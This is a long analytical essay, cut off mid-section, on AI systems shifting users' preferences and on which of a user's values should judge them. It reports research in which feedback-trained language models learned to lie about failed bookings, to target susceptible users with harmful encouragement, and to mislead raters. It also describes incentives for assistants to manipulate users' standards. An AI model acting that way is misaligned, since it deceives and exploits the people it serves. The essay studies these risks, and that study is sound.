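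The experiments may also have been too short or measured the wrong things. Opinions about current issues probably change faster than political identities, as a summary by the University of St.Gallen suggests. A platform earns more when users develop a taste for something it can supply endlessly, but not obviously when they change their minds about Ukraine. The accounts that X's users began to follow come closer to measuring such a taste than their opinions do.

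A shift in users' preferences also does not prove that the system gained from it. X's algorithm may have favored posts that attract attention, with the change in opinions as a side effect. To test for an incentive to shift preferences, researchers could give some people a recommender trained on immediate clicks and others one trained on long-run engagement, then compare how much each group changed, which none of these field experiments did.

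### What people click on and what they say they want

Engagement can also be a poor guide to what people want even when their preferences stay the same. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to start something but impulsively how long to continue. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is a fan of a distracting singer. If the singer's songs keep them listening for 30 minutes and calm music for 10, a system that maximizes listening time will play the singer.

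The user can correct the platform only by refusing what tempts them. With these numbers, they must turn the singer down more than two thirds of the time before calm music brings the platform more listening. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that a small extra signal, such as a "not this" button, makes it much easier. Chatbots can create the same conflict. For example, a therapy chatbot that mostly affirms what its user says may keep the user talking longer but delay their progress.

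Gauthier and colleagues' audit of what X showed people points to a similar gap. Of the participants who had been using the algorithmic feed, 68 percent said they used X for hard news. Yet posts from news organizations were 58 percent less common in that feed than in the chronological one, while posts from entertainment accounts were 21 percent more common. People can get news from other accounts, so this doesn't prove that the algorithm worked against their wishes. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased people's engagement but did not measurably improve their well-being.

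Clicks also don't show why a user clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students who open the same three articles on student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. The platform records the same clicks for both.

### What changes when the system can talk

Like recommenders, assistants can have an incentive to shift their users' preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that this incentive can arise whenever training rewards a system for satisfying preferences that it can influence. A recommender can only choose among existing items, whereas an assistant can write something for one particular person, answer their objections, and help them put their own view into words.

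Of these differences, the one that matters most for categories is that an assistant supplies words. In the simulations above, users come to want more of one kind of content, but the kinds stay the same. A recommender could show Ruth more videos about friendship, while her assistant could tell her that a real friend is simply someone who is there for her, a definition the assistant already meets. If training rewards the assistant for being rated a good friend, changing her definition could be easier than meeting the old one. None of the field experiments on feeds tested for such a change, so we can't infer its size from their small effects on opinions.

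An assistant could also make people predictable by keeping them as they are. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) models assistants that keep an estimate of each user's values and pull the user toward it. Because the estimate comes from the past, it can make the user slower to adapt when circumstances change. The user may not notice, and may keep using the assistant, because it still agrees with them. This too is a mathematical model with simulated people.

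Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment on language models, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

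In another setting, users asked for support with personal problems. Most rated sound advice highly, but some were easily swayed and preferred responses that encouraged their harmful wishes. The model learned to use information about users to distinguish the two groups. It encouraged the susceptible users' harmful wishes and treated everyone else properly, even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible.

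The obvious remedies only partly worked. When another AI model removed bad conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of the trip. Adding safety examples improved scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Training over conversations of up to ten turns did not make the models noticeably worse than training over one or two, although the theory of long-run incentives suggests it would. Williams and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to unstable training.

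These users were also simulated, and in the personal-support setting the model found people whose approval was already easy to win rather than changing anyone's standards. There is some evidence from real people. A study by Wen and others, which Williams and colleagues cite, found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead its raters about whether its answers are correct. But here too, the raters misjudged answers rather than changing their idea of what a correct answer is.

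The result about the 2 percent still shows that averages can miss a small group of susceptible users. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Surveys can miss them too. If 2 percent of users came to mean something else by "friend" and raised their ratings by seven points, as Ruth did, the average would rise by only 0.14 points. Researchers would have to look at how individual ratings changed, and ask the people with the largest changes to sort cases and rank their criteria.

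## Scoring an assistant by its users' earlier, current or later values

Even if researchers knew exactly how an assistant had changed its users' standards, they would still have to decide which standard to judge it by. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier wish or her current one. The choice is harder if the assistant helped produce her current wish by soothing her worries about her health, having learned in training that this satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well.

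### Letting the standard change

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action and the world moves from one state to another. A reward function scores each step. The system looks for a policy (a rule for what to do in each state) with the highest expected total score over a certain number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout.

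In the dynamic-reward version, or DR-MDP, the reward function can change. Carroll and colleagues add a set of standards, Θ, that the person could hold. Each standard θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), the score someone with that standard would give when action a takes the world from state s to state s′. A transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability of each combination of next state and next standard, so a single action can change both the world and how the person judges it. Ruth would give the same evening's conversation a 2 under one θ and a 9 under another.

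A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every standard the person could come to hold. Someone then has to choose which standard, or mixture of standards, to use.

A developer still has to choose which standard scores each step, even if a single reward function treats the person's standard as one more fact about the world. Using the standard the person holds at the time is one such choice, and it has serious problems.

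Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a no-assistant baseline, which is how the person's standards would have developed if the assistant had always done nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of standards more or less likely than under that baseline. A scoring method creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best under it influences the person. Both definitions include accidental side effects and welcome changes, such as a student coming to enjoy mathematics.

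### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. His two standards give these scores:

| Bob's standard | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

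Each standard also applies to times when Bob does not hold it. By his original standard, the system should not show him this material even if he has come to believe it, while by his later standard it should do so even if he has stopped believing it. No policy is best by both standards, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the developer scores each step by the standard Bob holds when the system acts. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original standard, and each later one scores 100. Over two steps, influencing Bob scores −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing scores 10 + 10 = 20. Over three steps, influencing him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

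Concluding from these numbers that Bob is better off assumes that scores from different times can be added together, and that 100 points mean the same to Bob before and after the change. One could also reply that Bob would object more strongly if he knew what was at stake. Over ten steps, influence earns 800 points and doing nothing earns 100, so Bob could block the influence by scoring his first objection at more than 800 instead of 100. But once he was a conspiracy theorist, he could raise his scores in the same way, so neither set of scores would ever be final.

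The numbers also can't show whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would energize her. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energized, she wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana, but a rule that uses only the scores and how they change must treat the two alike.

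The example leaves out facts that matter, such as how conspiracy theories persuade people. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that developers could collect every relevant fact about every kind of influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports a similar problem with real participants, whose moral judgments shifted between sessions. In later sessions, some participants considered fewer features of the cases. If they had stopped paying attention to the whole case, an AI should perhaps follow their earlier judgments, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. The judgments alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

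### Eight ways to score the same assistant

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, using Bob and several other invented people. One is Derek, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but if he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

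In the table, r(t, θ) is the score, under standard θ, of what happens at step t. The person's standard is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. Σ is the sum over all steps. Where chance is involved, the assistant maximizes the expected total. The last two columns show what the best policy does if Bob and Derek begin with their original standards and the horizon is at least three steps.

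| Objective | What the assistant maximizes | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(t, θₜ) | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Σ r(t, θ_H) | Influences him | Pushes him into poetry, stops at the last step |
| Initial | Σ r(t, θ₀) | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural-shift | Σ r(t, θ), averaged over the standards he might hold at step t with no assistant | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
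| Constrained real-time | Σ r(t, θₜ), using only policies that don't influence him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | r(t, θₜ) for the current step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | Σ r(t, θ*), where θ* is a standard someone has chosen | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single total; Σ r(t, θ) must be at least as high as under inaction for every θ | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

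**Real-time scoring** is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. But besides the problem in Bob's case, it can favor influence that is worse by every standard the person holds. Suppose a person's original standard gives inaction 5 points and an influencing action 0. The action replaces this standard with one that gives inaction 25 and the action 20. Inaction scores higher by both standards, but over three steps it earns only 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The new standard only adds 20 points to every score, as recalibration would. A developer who adds up Ruth's ratings could therefore reward an assistant merely for making her give higher ratings.

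**Final scoring** relies on hindsight, which often gives people a better understanding of their lives, but it leaves out the objections they had before they changed. In Bob's case, the 100-point penalty for the first conspiracy theory disappears because he ends up approving of it. Influence then scores higher even over a single step, by 100 points to 10.

**Initial scoring** seems to avoid both problems. If an assistant has to satisfy the standard Ruth held at the start, it gains nothing by making her easier to please. But that standard may have been wrong. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

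They call this reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, the system will keep him that way. If he recovers by chance, it will try to make him a conspiracy theorist again, because it still scores everything by the old measurement. Measuring again may not help, because if the system has kept his preferences in place, he will express the same ones.

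**Natural-shift scoring** is meant to avoid lock-in by judging the assistant by the standards a person would have come to hold without it. Carroll and colleagues used a version of this in their earlier work on recommender systems. If Charlie would have come to question his habits anyway, the chatbot gets credit for serving what he would then have wanted, but not for helping him reach a better view than he would have reached alone. Natural-shift scoring also fails with Derek, who would have kept his ambition without an assistant.

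**Constrained real-time scoring** uses the person's current standard but rules out any policy that changes how their standards develop, so the assistant can't gain by influencing people. However, in most of the paper's examples the only policy left is to do nothing. A tutor could not make a student care about history, even if the student would welcome the change both before and after it happened.

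**Myopic scoring** counts only the current step, so the assistant has no incentive to change users in order to score better later, but it can still change them as a side effect. In another example, readers like a clickbait headline more than ordinary news when they see it, but it leaves them disillusioned with the site. A myopic system shows the headline because its score doesn't count the later disillusionment.

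**Privileged scoring** uses one standard that somebody has judged to be right, and may give good results if they choose well. Philosophers have suggested the standard of an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can interview a person in either condition, so developers would have to guess what that person would say.

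### How Derek's ambition defeats itself

Derek's case suggests that an assistant can have a reason to change people's values even if it serves the ones they started with. Derek at first scores being a poet highly, so an assistant that maximizes this score will encourage him to write. Writing then turns him against the life of a poet. The assistant continues to encourage him because it still scores outcomes by his original standard, although he now gives each further step −10.

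The assistant gains nothing from Derek's dislike of poetry. It changes his values only because he can't get what he first wanted without changing. Ruth's values could change in the same way. Suppose she wants to become more independent of her family, and her assistant helps her. If living independently makes her think that family matters more, continuing to serve her first wish would mean working against her new one.

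Choosing Derek's ambition as the privileged standard leads to the same result. Carroll and colleagues also point out that scoring by his initial values would give the same recommendation however miserable he later became. Fixing the standard in advance therefore doesn't keep the person as they were, though this doesn't prove that the assistant should follow the later Derek, who may be wrong about poetry.

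### Requiring every standard to approve

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability, to allow some influence without deciding in general which kinds are legitimate. A policy is unambiguously desirable if its total is at least as high as that of inaction by every standard the person could come to hold:

Σ r(t, θ) under the policy ≥ Σ r(t, θ) under inaction, for every θ in Θ

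Inaction always passes this test, so Carroll and colleagues add a second condition. Among the policies that pass, the assistant must not use one if another does better by at least one standard and no worse by the rest.

Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and will come to prefer whichever one the AI encourages. No policy is best by all the values Taylor has or could come to have, but staying undecided is the worst outcome by all of them, so the AI may encourage either career. It doesn't have to compare the scores that the future cook and the future teacher would give.

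In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction. By his original standard, showing him a single conspiracy theory scores 110 points lower than doing nothing. By the same calculation, the trainer may not nudge Diana. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that requiring only robustness to different standards makes alignment trivial, and that we also need a way to evaluate how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is too cautious for many uses, but add that if none of a system's possible actions is unambiguously good, developers should consider whether to build it.

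ParetoUD is even stricter than it sounds because it counts every standard that some policy could produce, including those that only a manipulative assistant would create. Suppose an assistant could turn Ruth against her sister. By her new standard, a reminder to phone her sister might be worse than no reminder. ParetoUD would then forbid even an honest assistant from giving the reminder, although an honest assistant would never produce that standard. To prevent this, someone would have to decide which possible standards should not count, which is the kind of judgment the rule was supposed to avoid.

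### How far ahead the assistant plans

Researchers have given conflicting advice about whether a shorter horizon makes influence less likely. Carroll and colleagues explain the conflict by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes 20 conversations, a system that trains on only ten at a time can't learn to do it. A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile, as when Bob's system begins to benefit from it at the third step. But it can also discourage influence that has later drawbacks for the system. A news site that plans only one step ahead uses clickbait, while one that plans further shows ordinary news until the last step, then uses clickbait because readers' disillusionment would come too late to affect it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons.

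The paper's Theorem 1 covers real-time scoring in a simple setting where a person has only two possible standards, nothing happens by chance, and the change from one standard to the other is permanent. Suppose some policy would earn a higher average score per step after the change than any policy could earn in the long run without it. Then every optimal policy will make the change if the horizon is long enough, because any score lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

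Suppose Ruth would rate each conversation with an assistant 5 by her old idea of a friend and 9 by a new one. To change her idea, the assistant must spend 20 conversations pressing a definition on her that she finds tiresome, and she rates each of these 1. It loses 4 × 20 = 80 points compared with leaving her idea alone. Afterwards it gains 4 points per conversation, so it breaks even after 20 more and is ahead from the 41st conversation on. If the pressing took 200 conversations, the assistant would still come out ahead over a long enough horizon. The arithmetic is similar for Bob, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover his case, because he changes back if the assistant does nothing.

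When the reward from influence shrinks over time, a medium horizon can be the most dangerous. In an example from the paper's appendix, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence has a higher total score than inaction for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. A developer who shortens the horizon to prevent one kind of influence may therefore make another kind score higher than inaction.

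It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A recommender might choose one video at a time but pick whichever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough and viewers' behavior follows stable rules, repeated retraining approaches the policy that is best over the whole session. A developer who picks each reply to Ruth by its predicted effect on whether she renews her subscription would in practice be planning months ahead.

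### What ordinary training comes closest to

Most developers never explicitly choose among the eight objectives, but Carroll and colleagues argue that their training methods resemble some of them. The resemblance depends partly on what counts as a step. In the usual training, raters choose between two complete replies. If each word, or piece of a word, is a step, this is close to final scoring, because the rater judges the whole reply after it has affected their state of mind. The rater can then choose a reply because it flattered them, sounded authoritative or hid information. If a whole reply is a step, the same training is close to myopic scoring, because it optimizes only the next reply.

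Other ways of training the assistant would lead to other objectives. If users rated each reply as it arrived and the developer maximized the sum over the conversation, this would resemble real-time scoring. Using a single rating at the end would come closer to final scoring. A developer could also learn a user's preferences first and then train the assistant on long simulated conversations, which would amount to initial scoring and could lock those preferences in.

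A personalized assistant of the kind Tomašev and colleagues describe might plan many steps ahead using the user's current standard, then make a new plan whenever that standard changes. It would push Derek into poetry while he was ambitious, stop once he disliked it, and push him again if his ambition returned.

These comparisons rely on strong simplifications. Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant can work out a person's standard from the record it has, that people with the same standard change in the same ways, and that training covers the full range of people and situations. For ordinary ratings of replies, they also assume that raters return to the same starting point before each comparison. If these assumptions fail, the reward model blends the standards of many people at many moments, and training resembles privileged scoring by a standard that nobody chose and perhaps nobody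 holds.

Training rewards the assistant for swaying whoever rates its responses. If the developer uses paid raters, Ruth's standards may change only as a side effect. If users rate their own conversations, training rewards the assistant for swaying those users.

Ratings that people give in the moment also fail to record their earlier values. Bob's ratings show how he judges each step by his standard at the time, but not how he would have judged life as a conspiracy theorist before he became one. Ruth's evening ratings likewise don't show what she would have said about those evenings a year ago. A developer who wants to use initial scoring must ask users about such situations before they arise, or estimate their answers from other people who still hold the earlier standard.

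### What the model leaves out

Natural-shift scoring, constrained real-time scoring, ParetoUD and the definition of influence all depend on the no-assistant baseline. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice. In the clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction and call this choice somewhat arbitrary. For an assistant, inaction could mean refusing to answer, giving a plain answer, or not existing, and each would affect Ruth differently.

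The baseline may also disappear once assistants are common. A holdout group can show how Ruth might have developed without her own assistant, but not how her idea of friendship would have developed in a society without assistants. Developers could extrapolate from surveys taken before deployment, but older surveys are weaker evidence of what people would think now without assistants. Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution about influence when inaction is hard to define.

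Another limitation is that θ combines everything that affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs, moods and biases. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants the assistant to bring any, and a crude measurement would record this as a new standard. Carroll and colleagues think that such cases, and changes of belief, should generally not count as new standards, but they include them because current methods of learning preferences from feedback can't reliably separate them out.

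The model therefore records that Ruth's score rose from 2 to 9, but not whether her beliefs, her use of the scale or her idea of a friend changed. If a developer separated out her beliefs, scoring the assistant by them would reward it for deceiving her, so the developer might instead use the score she would give if she had true beliefs. That would deal with false beliefs, but not with a changed scale or a changed idea of a friend.

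The model also can't directly express what people think about being changed, because each reward function scores what the assistant does and what happens in the world, not the move from one standard to another. Ruth might be happy with her new idea of friendship but object to having got it from a company's product. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people could score such moves too, which might capture more clearly when influence is legitimate.

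The people in these examples are invented, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer knows every standard a person could hold and how each action would change it. Real developers know much less. But the eight objectives have problems even with this knowledge, so measuring users' preferences better would not be enough. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a general theory of which wishes should count.

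## Arguments for judging by earlier values and for judging by later ones

Each of the eight objectives uses some standard, but none includes a reason to give that standard authority over the others. Philosophers, economists and legal scholars have argued about this for decades, mostly over people whose values changed when they had children, started a new life or followed a government's advice. A developer can use their arguments to help decide whether to count Ruth's 2 or her 9.

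### Approval that the assistant did not produce

The best reason to use Ruth's earlier standard is that the assistant had no part in forming it. Suppose one developer sells a warm assistant and another a blunt one, and each assistant teaches its users to value what it offers. After a year, both get a 9 from their own users. These ratings don't help anyone decide which assistant to build, because users would have approved of either. Ratings by the users' earlier standards would be more informative because they could differ.

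The political theorist Jon Elster described a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, meaning one he formed by adjusting to the options he had. If we ask only how well his wants are satisfied, he has lost nothing. Elster objected to judging a society this way, because it could then do well by getting people to want less.

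Ruth may have adapted in a similar way. If the assistant was her only company most evenings, she had a reason to stop thinking that friends should need each other, since the assistant could not need her. Elster suggested that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when people's options change, whereas people rarely unlearn what they have found out. If Ruth made a close human friend and returned to her earlier view, her relaxed standard was probably an adaptation.

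But earlier preferences can be adaptive too. Perhaps Ruth used to think that friends must need her because everyone she knew thought of friendship that way. Her earlier standard is a useful check on the assistant because the assistant didn't shape it. But her circumstances did, so it may not have been the right idea of friendship.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that steer people but leave every option open. For example, an employer might enroll staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) considers whether the phrase refers to people's judgment before or after the nudge.

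Judging by earlier values and judging by later ones often give the same result. A man with heart disease who forgets his medicine is glad of his doctor's text reminders, and he would have said so in advance. A smoker who has failed to quit may welcome a frightening picture on the packet both before and after it works. If Ruth asks her assistant to remind her to phone her sister, its reminders are equally easy to judge.

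Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden disagree about how many people think they have a self-control problem like the smoker's. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any such problem, large or small, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden replied that this set a very low bar, and that the question began by telling respondents that many people believe they have this problem, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people choose to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week.

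Other cases are harder. Jonathan, one of Sunstein's invented people, likes to talk on the phone while driving. Vivid warnings make him stop, and then he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Mary has no prior view about health insurance, and she prefers whichever plan she is automatically enrolled in, whether it is cheap with limited coverage or expensive with better coverage.

Sunstein concedes that Mary's judgment can't determine which plan to give her, because she will be satisfied either way. Someone has to study her welfare directly or find out what informed people pick when they must choose for themselves. The standard still excludes plans she would dislike afterwards. But Sunstein admits that it may not be comforting to approve of a nudge that people endorse because it changed them, and he recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

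A developer using this standard could rule out an assistant that Ruth came to resent, but could not choose between one that deepened her idea of friendship and one that made it shallower if she would be content with either.

Sugden thinks that Sunstein is wrong to describe such cases as changes of preference. In another of Sunstein's examples, a doctor persuades Thomas to have an operation by stressing what he could lose without it, and Thomas is happy with his decision. Sugden imagines that, shortly before the surgery, Thomas reads a website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. In his view, Thomas's preference depended on the context all along, so we can't use Thomas's judgment to decide which context he should choose in. Sugden also doubts that people have consistent preferences beneath their errors that a more careful inquiry could uncover.

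Sugden's objection to later approval also applies to earlier values. Ruth might have given her 2 just after Sunday lunch with her sister, and her 9 late at night after a long conversation with the assistant. If her answers depend on the setting, the developer has no single earlier standard to return to. Asking her in several settings would help only if her answers mostly agreed.

### What only the later person can know

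In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and love it, but they can't explain what it is like to someone who is still human. Paul argues that some real decisions, such as whether to have a first child, are like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes epistemic change, in which people learn what such an experience is like, from personal change, in which their core preferences or goals change.

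Ruth gave her first rating before she had ever spent an evening talking with an assistant, which is a reason to judge by later values. Paul compares such cases to trying durian, a fruit that some people find delicious and others repulsive. Someone who has never eaten durian can't choose between it and pineapple based on which taste they prefer, however many descriptions they have heard. Ruth may likewise have based her rating of 2 only on descriptions of such an evening.

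However, Paul does not recommend relying on the vampires, because their enthusiasm reflects preferences that the human making the decision does not share. Paul suggests choosing based on whether we want to discover who we will become. This could help someone about to start using an assistant, but not an evaluator judging it a year later. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that people's own judgment may give no unique answer for life-changing decisions, since they might be happy either way.

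An evaluator should give more authority to what people have learned than to what they have come to want. Someone can learn how durian tastes without coming to like it. Ruth has learned how it feels to have company every evening that requires nothing of her, so she can now judge that feeling better than her earlier self could. But this doesn't teach her whether a friend must be able to need her, since she already had decades of experience with friends who did. If nobody has needed her for a year, her earlier self may have known more about what being needed is like.

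Later values can also be better because the earlier ones were unjust. Until 1991, English courts generally held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. If an assistant advises couples, nobody should judge it by a concept of rape that excludes those cases. But we prefer the later concept because there are strong arguments for it, and we would prefer it even if it had come first. A defender of Ruth's new idea of friendship needs an argument too, and might argue, for example, that the wish to be needed kept her in friendships that made her miserable.

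The later person also has to live with the result. An assistant that followed Ruth's old wishes might be brusque in ways she no longer likes, and she would have to put up with that. This argument is weaker when other people also have to live with the result, as Ruth's sister would if Ruth visited her less because she now thinks that closeness requires less.

### Whether past desires still count

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether people have any reason to fulfill desires they have lost. In one example, Parfit has spent fifty years paying into a fund to protect Venice, wanting above all to help save the city, and then stops caring about it. If a desire counts the same whenever in life it is held, but counts for more the longer it lasts, the fifty-year desire could outweigh anything Parfit will want in the few years left, making it irrational to stop paying.

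Parfit thinks most people would find such a conclusion hard to believe, and gives an example from his own life. From the age of 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he later lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. It seems odd that his old desire would still give him a strong reason to write poems. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's case for ignoring such desires. But if Parfit is right, Ruth's old standard does not have a claim on the developer merely because she held it for thirty years.

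People attach an unspoken condition to some of their desires. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to only if they still feel like it then. Other desires, such as those about what happens after one's death, have no such condition. Before people start using an assistant, a developer could ask them whether it should keep to their current standard even if they stop caring about it. Alice, in the example by Carroll and colleagues, in effect answered yes when she told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But Parfit's wish to be a poet was unconditional too, so even a yes may not be enough to justify judging the assistant by the user's earlier values.

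Parfit treats desires differently when they depend on a judgment about what is worthwhile, as many of Ruth's wishes about friends do. People who have rejected an ideal can reasonably ignore the desires that came with it. By the same reasoning, people can ignore ideals they don't yet have. In an example Parfit borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If he thinks those future values are worthless, he need not give them the same weight as his present ones.

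On this view, people should act on the values they accept at the time. Ruth can follow it today, but a year ago it would have supported her old standard just as firmly. Because the developer is not Ruth, it needs some other reason to choose between her earlier and later values.

Parfit makes an exception for people who think their values have been getting worse, and says they should give more weight to what they used to value. His example of failing judgment is poets who make worse selections in each edition of their *Selected Poems*. But people who recognize such a decline still believe in their old values, even if they care less about them. If the assistant made Ruth's idea of friendship worse without her noticing, this exception would not apply to her.

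### Weighing the selves against each other

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, proposes giving weight to past, present and future selves. People who make a decision act on behalf of all their selves, much as a government acts on behalf of citizens with different values. The main example is someone deciding whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew gives two versions, with numbers for how much the person values each life:

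| Version | When | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | Before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

If they don't adopt, their values stay as they were before.

The government might want to nudge the Unhappy Parent to adopt. One could accept such a nudge only if the person prefers adoption both before and after adopting. The Unhappy Parent does, so the nudge would be acceptable, even though it would leave them with a life they value at 12 instead of one they value at 120.

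Pettigrew averages the selves' values instead. Suppose the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter. For the Happy Parent, adopting is worth 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free. For the Unhappy Parent, it is worth 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, compared with 120. Pettigrew accepts a nudge only if such averages favor it both before and after, so nudging the Happy Parent is legitimate but nudging the Unhappy Parent is not.

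On Pettigrew's theory, people can partly choose how much weight to give their past, present and future selves, but they must give every self some weight unless they find its values morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self whom the decision will especially affect. They may give less to a future self in whom they hardly recognize themselves. The theory therefore gives some support to both sides, and a developer who followed it could not ignore either the earlier or the later Ruth.

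But enough later enthusiasm can outweigh almost any earlier reluctance. In the Happy Parent's case, any later value above 24 would have favored adoption beforehand. An assistant could therefore pass this test by making its users fond enough of it. The average is also meaningless if parents merely use higher numbers without valuing things more. None of the considerations that Pettigrew gives for setting the weights concerns how a self came to have its values, which is the focus of process-based standards.

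### When the earlier and later person mean different things

The person in Pettigrew's example compares the same two lives before and after adopting, but Ruth's earlier and later selves may mean different things by the same words. Suppose that last year she wrote in a survey, "I want my friends to be loyal", and that she would write the same today. Last year she meant two old schoolmates and a colleague. She now also counts the assistant as a friend, but no longer counts the colleague, who takes days to reply and once forgot to collect her from the hospital. Her friends are more loyal than ever in her new terms, but in her old terms she has lost a friend and gained none. A developer who wants to judge by her earlier values must therefore translate her earlier wish into her new terms.

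*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) discusses the same problem for AI systems. A programmer might give a system a goal that depends on the movement of atoms, such as keeping a region at a certain temperature. If the system then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the system's model of its environment.

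A programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the system's inputs, such as a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the programmer wants. Using Ruth's rating as the goal would have the same drawback.

De Blanc instead proposes a map φ from the new model to the old one. The system scores a state x in its new model by applying its old goal U to the corresponding old state, φ(x), so the score is U(φ(x)). De Blanc's program looks for the map that makes the two models agree as closely as possible about what the system will sense and what its actions will do.

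In the test case, a system's goal is to be at the right end of a corridor. Its first model of the corridor has four positions, and its corrected model has five. The best map between the models matches the new right end to the old one, so the goal stays the same. But it matches the new middle position about equally to the two old inner positions. If the goal had been the second position from the left, the new middle position would have scored about one half, even though that goal gave every position in the old model a score of either 0 or 1.

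The assistant could be a middle case of this kind for Ruth, partly like a friend and partly like a diary. De Blanc's method also matches only what the two models predict, whereas the concept of a friend includes obligations. Two people could predict all the same events and still disagree about what friends owe each other. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and recommends studying how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

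### Three translations of one wish

Suppose the developer is considering having the assistant choose advertisements for Ruth based on what she confides in it. Whether this conflicts with her old wish for loyal friends depends on how that wish is translated.

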